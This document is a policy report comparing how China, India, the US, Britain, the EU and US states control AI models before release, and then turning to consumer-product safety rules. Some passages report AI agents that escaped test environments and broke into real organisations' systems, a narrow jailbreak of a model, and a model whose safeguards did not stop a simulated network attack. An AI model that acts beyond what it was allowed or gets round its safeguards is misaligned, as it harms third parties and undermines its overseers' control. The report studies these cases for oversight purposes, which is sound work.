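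The government also softened the rule before it took effect. The draft of April 2023 would have made developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all training data and outputs, which no developer could do. Singer and Sheehan describe how scholars and companies, including Baidu, pressed for changes, many of which were adopted in the final version. That version calls for "effective measures" to improve accuracy. Officials were worried about a weak economy and about falling behind American companies after the release of ChatGPT, and were ready to give up some control, so lighter rules and faster growth may share a cause.

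Chinese developers also had advantages that did not come from filing. Regulation and censorship had long kept major Western competitors out of the home market, and government venture funds had invested in technology since 2005. According to the Lawfare article, companies must get permission before they can use public vouchers for computing power or compete for government contracts. State-owned firms account for about 22% of registered tools, according to Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry*, and supply funding, data and places to test products. A Chinese founder can weigh a few months' delay against these benefits, but a founder in a country of one million people would face the delay with few of them.

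A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that even China's CAC could not keep up with the volume of reviews and was considering full review for high-risk models only. China's experience shows that a wait of two to five months need not cripple an AI industry with a huge, protected home market, but it is weak evidence of how such a wait would affect startups in a small, open economy.

### India's two-week gate

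On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling social media companies and other online platforms to obtain "explicit permission" before deploying "under-tested and unreliable" AI models for Indian users (Nachiappan, 2024, *India's Nimble AI Approach*). It also told them to guard against bias and suggested pop-up messages to warn users that a model could be wrong. Platforms had about two weeks to report what they had done. The advisory followed one on deepfakes from December 2023.

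Startup founders objected at once. Aravind Srinivas, head of the AI search company Perplexity, called the requirement a "bad move by India", IPRMENTLAW reports. The government then said the requirement applied only to "large" platforms, according to The Indian Express' *Centre scraps requirement to seek its nod before launching untested AI*. This only partly helped startups, because a startup that builds on a large company's model still cannot launch if that company is waiting for permission.

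On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory. The new version dropped the permission requirement and the compliance report, according to Lexplosion's *MeitY publishes revised advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries*. Platforms still had to label untested models as possibly unreliable.

Nachiappan regards the reversal as a sign of nimble government. It was better than defending a bad rule for years, but the ministry could have found the faults before issuing the rule by working through one hypothetical application.

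Suppose a company wants to launch a chatbot in Bengaluru on 4 March. It must first decide whether the model is "under-tested" or "unreliable", terms the advisory does not define. "Unreliable" could cover every language model, since they all make mistakes. But the company could also declare its own model well tested and launch without requesting permission, so the requirement would stop only developers who are candid about their models' shortcomings.

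If the company does apply, it needs permission from the "Government of India", but the advisory does not name an office to review the model or specify what evidence to submit. It sets no deadline for an answer and offers no appeal against a refusal. The penalty for ignoring the advisory is also uncertain. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* explains that advisories are not binding rules under Indian law. But the ministry had tied this one to platforms' existing legal duties of due diligence, so a cautious lawyer would be unlikely to recommend ignoring it.

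India's *AI Governance Guidelines*, which the ministry published in November 2025, rely instead on existing law, such as data protection rules, and on voluntary commitments by companies. For now, they propose neither a requirement for permission before release nor a separate AI law. A governance group would coordinate the ministries, with technical support from an AI Safety Institute, and a national database would collect reports of AI incidents. Under this approach, startups don't have to wait for approval, but no official has the power to hold back a dangerous model.

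### What a permission gate needs

Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, compares China's system with the American government's new agreements to test models before release. Carvao warns that such review is risky without statutory limits, clear standards, rights of appeal, timelines and protection from political interference. These conditions help make review fair, but China's system meets few of them and still operates, so the minimum requirements for a working system must be different.

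To require permission before release, a government needs at least the power to block a product, a written rule for when review is required, a test with a pass mark, enough staff to run it, and a market that developers are willing to wait to enter. China has all five. India had the market in March 2024, but its advisory provided none of the other four.

For a state with three reviewers, the number of applications matters most. If each review takes one reviewer a month, they could complete at most 36 a year, while the CAC accepted 133 full filings in two months. A small state therefore could not require review as broadly as China does, and would have to require permission only for a few models above a high threshold.

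The law would also have to specify what happens when the office misses a deadline for a decision. Automatic approval will let through models that nobody has examined if the office is overworked, while automatic refusal could keep new models off the market after a single resignation. A tolerable compromise might allow one extension, provided the office states in writing what evidence it still lacks.

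A state cannot meet the fifth condition by hiring staff or drafting carefully. Schwab and colleagues found that none of the jurisdictions they studied outside the EU had a binding requirement for developers to have their models evaluated, so a small state that required permission before release would be demanding something that much larger markets do not. A developer might skip the country rather than wait, which would leave residents with open-weight models that no developer monitors.

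## Government testing by agreement in the United States and Britain

American and British officials test some frontier models before release, although neither country has a national law requiring developers to cooperate. Developers give them access by agreement and, in principle, can release the models whatever the testers find. In the summer of 2026, however, the American arrangement came close to a permission requirement like China's, even though Congress had passed no new law.

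### Agreements with five developers

The American testers work at a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By late October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

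Anthropic and OpenAI first signed agreements in 2024. On 5 May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The agreements cover testing before and after release, so the count doesn't show how many models CAISI tested before release.

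Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers measure what the model can do, whereas tests of the version ordinary customers use would mostly measure how often it refuses. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

The arrangement depends heavily on who is in office. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* describes the May agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had prioritized rapid innovation. CAISI also had a new director, Chris Fall. His predecessor, a former Anthropic employee, had reportedly lost the job after four days.

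### The order of 2 June

The administration changed course after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, in April. The White House drafted an executive order, abruptly postponed the signing in late May and issued a nearly identical text on 2 June (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The main change was to the government's early access to models, which the signed order limits to 30 days. The May draft allowed up to 90 days and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

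The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets the director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, decide which models it covers. The director relies on classified tests of hacking ability and consults other officials. A developer can ask whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. This is meant to give operators of critical infrastructure time to repair their systems before everyone else gets the model.

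All of this is voluntary. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Hayes and colleagues point out that a developer can decline without legal penalty and that officials gain no power to delay a launch.

The public may have to wait longer than 30 days, because the period for trusted partners comes afterwards and the order sets no limit on it. Hayes and colleagues also note that if a developer plans to fix a security flaw in its next model, its customers may have to wait another month for the fix while officials examine it.

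The order's definition of a covered model also leaves out two of the main concerns about frontier models. A model that was very good at helping a novice make a pathogen, or prone to acting without authorisation, could fall outside the order because its hacking skills were ordinary. CAISI could still examine such a model under its own agreements.

### Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company switched off both models for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used its export-control powers, which exist to limit foreign access to sensitive technology.

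According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some software and fix its flaws. The company wrote that the flaws Fable found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. The government has not published its own account, so outsiders can't judge whether it knew of a more serious problem.

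Early testing had not prevented Fable's withdrawal. In the weeks before launch, the American government, AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had said openly that narrower ones probably could not be prevented, and a narrow one was apparently enough to prompt the withdrawal. Developers and testers had no agreed standard for how good the safeguards needed to be. Without one, even a model that has done well in testing can be withdrawn over an expected weakness.

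The legal basis was probably the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. That law lets the Commerce Department privately notify a company by letter that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department has often sent such letters about chips bound for China, usually naming specific customers. A letter covering every foreign national was unprecedented, and on its face it would have included the British officials who had just tested the model.

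OpenAI, the next company to launch, showed the government its plans and GPT-5.6's capabilities in advance. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said it limited the release at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the change "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

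### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they finished it on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official confirmed that the tests of hacking ability were final but did not explain what they measured or how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed days earlier that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. The White House also declined to say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

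Attempts to get the document published have failed. Hale (2026) reported on 3 September, in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for information about it. The two sides reached an agreement that month. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

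The White House previewed the framework to a selected group of companies in August but mostly left out smaller and open-source developers, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. More than 25 organisations from the left and the right have asked for it to be published. They argue that secrecy helps the largest companies, which can prepare for a review while their competitors have to guess.

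The complaint is stronger for small developers of closed models than for developers of open-weight ones. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three people familiar with the policy, that it does not apply to open-weight models. If so, open-weight developers have less to prepare for, though the only sources for the exemption are anonymous.

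Exempting open-weight models is a reasonable way to save effort, since they are still less capable than the best closed models. But it is an odd safety measure, because it concentrates the early checks on hosted models, which are the easiest to withdraw later.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to a licence, because officials set the standard a model must meet, influence who gets it early and decide when the public can have it. It regards the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI may have agreed freely to hold back GPT-5.6, but it did so two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

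The think tank also calls the directive a stark contradiction of the June order. The directive did contradict the order's spirit, but the order's wording leaves room for it. The order says that "this section" does not create a licensing power, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, which for the Commerce Department included requiring export licences. A small country that promises developers a purely voluntary scheme can expect their lawyers to look for similar gaps.

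Speed is one argument for the administration's approach. Officials finished the framework within two months of the order's signing, while the bills introduced in Congress on the subject are still early attempts. The twelve-day wait is also short compared with the two to five months typical in China. The order presents the approach as a way to avoid "overly burdensome regulation" while getting secure technology into use quickly. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) adds the aims of protecting critical infrastructure and keeping the country's lead in AI.

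Flexibility is another advantage. NIST wrote that the agreements leave room to respond quickly as AI advances. The NSA can presumably change its threshold whenever models improve, whereas the European Union has struggled to update one written into law.

Governments have good reason to keep test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train on them. Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations, gave this reason for withholding the data behind DualChem, a set of 600 questions it developed with CAISI to measure whether models help with dangerous chemistry. Governments can still publish the subjects, the pass mark, the deadline and the way to appeal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the related argument that people should not have to accept AI's most consequential outputs on faith in institutions instead of verifiable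 evidence.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines officials accepting one political party as a trusted partner before an election and refusing the other. Its worry about retaliation is better supported, because the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February. Just Security said it was unclear why the government singled out Anthropic's models, and noted that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by publishing its reasons.

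The critics accept that the government should have the power to stop a release, but object to a power with no published criteria. Anthropic wrote that officials should be able to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent statutory process. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

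One shutdown and one twelve-day delay are only two cases, and "licensing" may prove too strong a word if later releases go ahead without official approval. But it seems about right for June and July 2026, when a developer planning a launch would have been reckless to treat a government request as optional.

Buyers can also make voluntary testing a requirement in practice. Hayes and colleagues expect voluntary terms to move into procurement standards and contracts. This may already be starting, since NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will support evaluations when federal agencies buy AI. PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) suggests that banks and other regulated companies may also treat the government's check as a seal of inspection. Once enough customers insist on the check, a developer can hardly refuse it, regardless of the order's terms.

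### How Britain's institute works

UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model or delay its release. It has nonetheless tested frontier models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on the first two years of results.

UK AISI gets access through agreements made by the British government and by the institute itself. The government has signed broad memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, all of which include a commitment to work with the institute. UK AISI also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind that provides for shared data and joint publications. The developers benefit because the institute's staff are good at finding faults in models. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI has described working with the American and British institutes to find and fix security flaws, including in its AI agents.

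When AISI finds a problem before release, it can tell the developer and the British government. The developer decides whether to fix the model, delay its release or release it unchanged. The public may never learn about a flaw that the developer fixes before release.

The institute publishes some of its work on particular models, including accounts, released in late 2024 and listed by UK AISI, of its pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In August 2026 it disclosed a serious incident in its own testing, in which agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models acted without authorisation against real people and organisations. The institute changed its evaluation procedures and warned of "a shift in the risk landscape", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). The episode is a warning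 to states that want to run such tests themselves, since even an experienced laboratory failed to contain the agents it was testing.

Testers do not always need an agreement. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested the model between those dates and published their first results on 23 July, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

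The testers used AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5 and GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June, reached 11. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and in one run out of ten it completed all 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

The testers also tried Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. It never used one to gain full control of the target, whereas the best models did so for 20 of the 41 on average.

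One success in ten runs is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no defenders, and an attacker faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The report was still specific enough to act on. A health ministry with no AI laboratory could read on 23 July that a downloadable model capable of breaking into a small, badly defended network was probably days away, and tell its hospitals to speed up their security updates.

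### What a small state would be missing

A small state could easily copy the text of these agreements, but developers would have much less reason to sign. The American government is a large customer for many of these companies, has legal authority over their headquarters and has shown that it can shut a product down. Britain has less power over them but can offer skilled testing and a relationship with a sizeable government. If a country of one million people asked for 30 days with an unreleased model, the developer would probably decline and refer it to the public documentation.

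A small agency might do better with a narrower offer that is useful to the developer. Safeguards may work less well in languages that developers have neglected, and the agency could recruit fluent speakers to look for such failures. In exchange, it could ask for a few days' access before local launch and permission to publish a summary. The developer would still make the release decision and could leave the agreement at any time.

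The small state would also struggle to benefit from American tests that it did not take part in. A central bank deciding in July 2026 whether its payment companies could use GPT-5.6 would have known that the US government had asked for a limited preview and then agreed to a broad launch. It could not have told from this whether the model had passed a demanding test, OpenAI had fixed a problem, or officials had run out of objections. Even a one-page public summary of the tests and their results would have helped more than the news of the approval.

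CAISI does publish assessments, but the recent ones on NIST's list are mainly of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. These are useful to a foreign regulator, especially since anyone can download the models, but they provide little information about the closed American models that banks and ministries are more likely to buy as a service.

Asking CAISI to fill that gap may not work. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" among the centre's duties. A foreign regulator that wanted test results in order to keep an American model off its market would be asking an agency whose job includes opposing such rules.

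## Developers' own assessments backed by penalties in the European Union and US states

The European Union and three American states leave most of the testing to the developer, which records its findings and releases the model without waiting for an official to agree. The authorities can fine the developer if the documents later prove false or if it breaks its own safety rules. This is a weaker control than China's, because only missing paperwork can block a release. But the duties are set out in public law, so a developer can find out in advance what it has to do, which OpenAI and Anthropic could not in Washington in June 2026.

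### What a developer owes the EU

Every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, give part of it to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. These risks include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

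The AI Act specifies little about how thorough an evaluation must be. Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which outside experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025. Euronews (2026) reports that most leading Western developers signed it, but Meta did not. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that non-signatories must still obey the Act and can show by other means that they do.

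Under the Code, a developer of a model with systemic risk writes two main documents. The first is a Framework, the company's standing policy on which risks it looks for, how much risk it will accept and what it will do when a model approaches that limit. The second is a Model Report, which applies the policy to one model and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) calls for signatories to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule a risk out, and to keep checking whether their safeguards work.

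| Document | When it is due | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Notification of a systemic-risk model | Within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold | The Commission |
| Framework | Within five business days of the company confirming it | The AI Office |
| Model Report | By release, though the full version may follow up to 15 business days later | The AI Office |
| Summary of training content | By release | The public |
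| Information for companies building on the model | By release | Those companies |
| First report of a serious incident | 2 to 15 days after the developer learns of its model's involvement | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A model could go on sale the same day the office receives its Model Report, since no step in the table requires the office's approval. A developer that wants the extra 15 business days must be acting in good faith and send an interim report first.

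Deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. According to the law firm BCLP, developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code allows ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, such as damage to health or property.

The Code also calls for developers to use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe or the developers searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception is realistic because few qualified evaluators exist, but it means the EU does not guarantee an outside check.

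### Powers in force since August 2026

The AI Office could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine its developer. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

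For an evaluation, the Commission can now require any access the developer's own employees have, including to the source code and the weights. Britain's AI Security Institute has to negotiate for such access. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging, so that the developer doesn't learn which tests the officials ran. It can appoint outside experts, after checking their contracts with developers over at least the previous twelve months.

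It is less clear whether the Commission can take a model off the market. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that ignores the request. The implementing regulation also lets it order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage. Given these powers, Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who sits on Ireland's AI advisory council, seems to have gone too far in telling MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models and that fines are its strongest power.

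The first developer to receive an interim order might well challenge it in court, because the power to issue one appears in a procedural regulation, while the Act itself refers only to requests. Scannell's other objection, that an order may not matter much if the model is still available on the internet, is harder to answer.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

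### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Steptoe notes that the amendment postponed the rules for high-risk uses but left the duties on general-purpose models in place.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) affects frontier developers mainly by putting more of their products under one supervisor, the AI Office. The Office alone supervises most AI systems whose model and application come from the same corporate group, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include systems for critical infrastructure and those that banks provide. A national authority that suspects a breach in a system the Office supervises can ask it to act, and the Office must answer within four months.

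The amended law also lets the AI Office recover the full cost of its supervision and enforcement from a company that has broken the rules on AI systems. A regulator with little money could copy that clause, but it would have to pay for the investigation first and would recover nothing if the company had complied.

The EU is concentrating this work in a small office. Before the new powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports them. The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the office but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

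### The first inquiries

The Commission began by writing to AI companies for information. By early September it had sent requests to more than 30 companies worldwide, according to MLex. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said some developers had received no request because officials were already in close contact with them.

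OpenAI and Anthropic came under scrutiny next because their AI agents had left test environments during the summer and broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. The European Commission records that the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October.

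Stanciuc (2026), citing a Bloomberg article, reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. Officially, it has only sent requests and is assessing the replies. Even with 40 safety staff, the Commission has needed about five months from the first disclosure to get close to opening a formal case.

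The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not apply, because it exempts "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market. OpenAI's agents ran on unreleased models in what the company thought was a contained test. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked real systems.

The Commission told MLex that a developer's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty. In his view, the danger begins once the technology exists, and developers may have to reduce some risks before launch. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that nobody should read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" for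 an agent that leaves a controlled environment.

On the wording alone, the companies seem to have a good case for the tests themselves, since "real-world testing" most naturally means testing that someone planned to do in the real world, but this is a bad result for a law about systemic risk. A country writing its own law could avoid the dispute by ending the research exemption once a model acts on a computer system whose owner has not agreed to the test.

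### California, New York and Illinois

The US state laws are narrower than the EU's and depend more on publication. California's SB 53 came first, as a pared-down successor to a bill Governor Newsom had vetoed, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed a good deal from SB 53, but an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it into line, IAPP reports. In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) thinks the three laws are intentionally coordinated.

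All three use SB 53's thresholds for training compute and revenue. According to KPMG's (2026) summary, their central requirement is that large developers write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition excludes most of the harms a consumer regulator deals with.

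| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for disclosure to the state; January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Who can seek civil penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
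| Private lawsuits | Employees can sue over retaliation | Barred | Barred |

The Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the entries on lawsuits come from the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

In California, a developer must also publish a transparency report no later than the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessment and state how far outside evaluators were involved. As in the EU, the developer can release the model before anyone has read the report.

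California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. Illinois also requires reports of significant safety incidents, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The state penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's computing costs for the third quarter of 2026 works out to $1 million about every 13 minutes. Fines this small can't deter a frontier developer by themselves. A developer found to have published a false safety report may lose more through lawsuits and lost customers.

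SB 53's definition of an incident is a more serious weakness. Loss of control over a model is reportable in its own right only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an agent broke into a company's servers and hurt nobody, the break-in would probably not meet that test, although it might fall under another part of the definition. The EU's category for cybersecurity breaches, which must be reported within five days, fits such a case much better.

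Neither California nor the EU requires developers to report near misses or has a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report, according to a comparison by Gomez and colleagues cited by Schwab and colleagues. A hospital regulator would recognise the problem, since near misses often reveal a danger before it harms anyone.

### Illinois and the outside auditor

According to the law firm Akerman, California and New York require developers to follow their published frameworks, but neither has a clear mechanism for verifying compliance. Illinois will make large developers hire an independent third party each year to check.

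The auditor checks whether the company kept its promises, not whether the model is safe. A developer that promises to "consider external input where appropriate" will pass much more easily than one that promises outside experts will test every major model for biological risk. Without a minimum standard for the framework's contents, an audit could reward vagueness. It should still catch a company that skips tests it said it would run, which a reader in another country has almost no way to discover alone.

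### What the first year showed

Only California's main duties applied during 2026, so there is little evidence. The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on SB 53, by Ziosi and twelve co-authors, describes the law's approach as "trust but verify". Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies can check their claims. The report presents this as a way to avoid choosing between early rules, which may entrench the wrong policies, and waiting for better evidence, which leaves people exposed.

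It calls the law a critical first step but finds verification underdeveloped. California still needs stronger evaluators and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The state also has no adequate answer yet to AI systems that take over AI research and speed up their own improvement. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic and one of the advisers has joined OpenAI, though calling for more verification does little to favour either company.

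Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) is harsher. It scores the law against ten governance principles and finds only partial or vague alignment. It also questions whether a system centred on disclosure can deal with catastrophic risk at all.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reviewed American and foreign proposals up to June 2026 and found that the stricter state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice had passed. The leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks, so the laws probably caused little new testing. They mainly make it an offence to quietly abandon a published framework or to lie about following it.

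### Reading the reports in a small office

Self-assessment saves a regulator a great deal of work. If a developer's public documents for one model run to 200 pages and an official reads ten pages an hour, reading the documents for thirty models a year would take 600 hours, or about a third of one person's working time. An office of three could do this alongside other work.

An official without technical training can do some of the reading, such as checking whether the framework promises outside testing and whether the transparency report names an outside tester. The official can also notice when a company that tested for cyberattack risks last year does not mention them this year, or when a "substantially modified" model has no new report.

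Questioning a developer's result is harder. If a developer writes that its model gives novices no meaningful help with a pathogen, the reader has to judge whether the testers tried hard enough and whether the questions resembled the real task. The AI Office could tell OpenAI and Anthropic that their documents were insufficient because its staff knew what was missing. An office without such staff will tend to accept any well-written document, making its review a formality even if it reads every page.

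A small state can use, free of charge, the frameworks and transparency reports published under the US state laws, the EU's summaries of training content and the Commission's list of systemic-risk models, all of which are public. The Code calls for signatories to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. From January 2027, California's emergency services office must also publish a yearly anonymised summary of the incidents it receives. In California, developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but must describe what kind of information they left out and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows.

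The most useful documents stay confidential, including the full Model Reports, individual incident reports and companies' replies to the Commission's requests. The Commission's rules protect other parties' business secrets in its case files even from the company under investigation, so a ministry outside the EU is unlikely to receive copies of these documents.

Whether developers will volunteer the same documents elsewhere is disputed. Schwab and colleagues describe one argument that they won't, which is that the model is identical in every market, so a company can cheaply give European customers full documentation and everyone else much less. The opposing argument is that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and building a less safe version for other countries would cost more than it saved. Both arguments can be true, so a small country may well benefit from safeguards built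 for Europe without seeing the evidence that they work.

Developers could also publish less in future. CSIS notes that the US government wants a federal framework that would override state laws, and Congress could replace California's publication duties with weaker ones. A small state that wants these reports should therefore write its own request for them into its law or its purchasing contracts. It can ask for the frameworks and transparency reports as published, for the Model Report in confidence and, from 2028, for the Illinois audit. The developer will already have prepared all of these for others, so it cannot easily object that writing them is too much work.

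## What consumer-product safety rules do before sale, and how far they fit AI models

Leaving the developer to do the testing and keep the records is an old idea in consumer safety. No official approves a kettle, a bookshelf or a plastic dinosaur before a shop sells it. The maker must ensure that the product is safe, and the state mostly steps in afterwards, if something goes wrong. This approach lets fairly small agencies oversee millions of products, which makes it appealing for an office with three reviewers.

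### Five levels of checking

Conformity assessment is the procedure a company uses to show that a product meets legal requirements before selling it. The procedure is stricter for products that could do more harm.

| Level | Who checks before sale | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General duty to sell safe goods | The maker, by its own methods | A bookshelf in the EU |
| Declaration against a standard | The maker, using published tests | Most toys in the EU |
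| Laboratory testing | An accredited laboratory, meaning one whose competence an official body has confirmed | A toy in the United States |
| Certification | A body that the state has designated to judge the product or the maker's quality controls | A pacemaker in the EU |
| Official approval | A state agency | A new medicine |

A laboratory only reports what it measured, while a designated body, called a "notified body" in EU law, decides whether the maker gets the certificate it needs. Most notified bodies are private companies, and the makers pay them.

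Only the last level resembles China's permission gate. At the other four, the state's main tool is market surveillance, in which inspectors check products already on sale and can order a company to correct or withdraw them.

### A toy train from design to recall

Suppose a Vietnamese company designs a wooden train for two-year-olds, with magnetic couplings, and wants to sell it in the EU. The company first works out how the train could hurt a child. The paint might contain lead, or a magnet might come loose. If a child swallows two magnets, they can attract each other through the walls of the bowel and perforate it.

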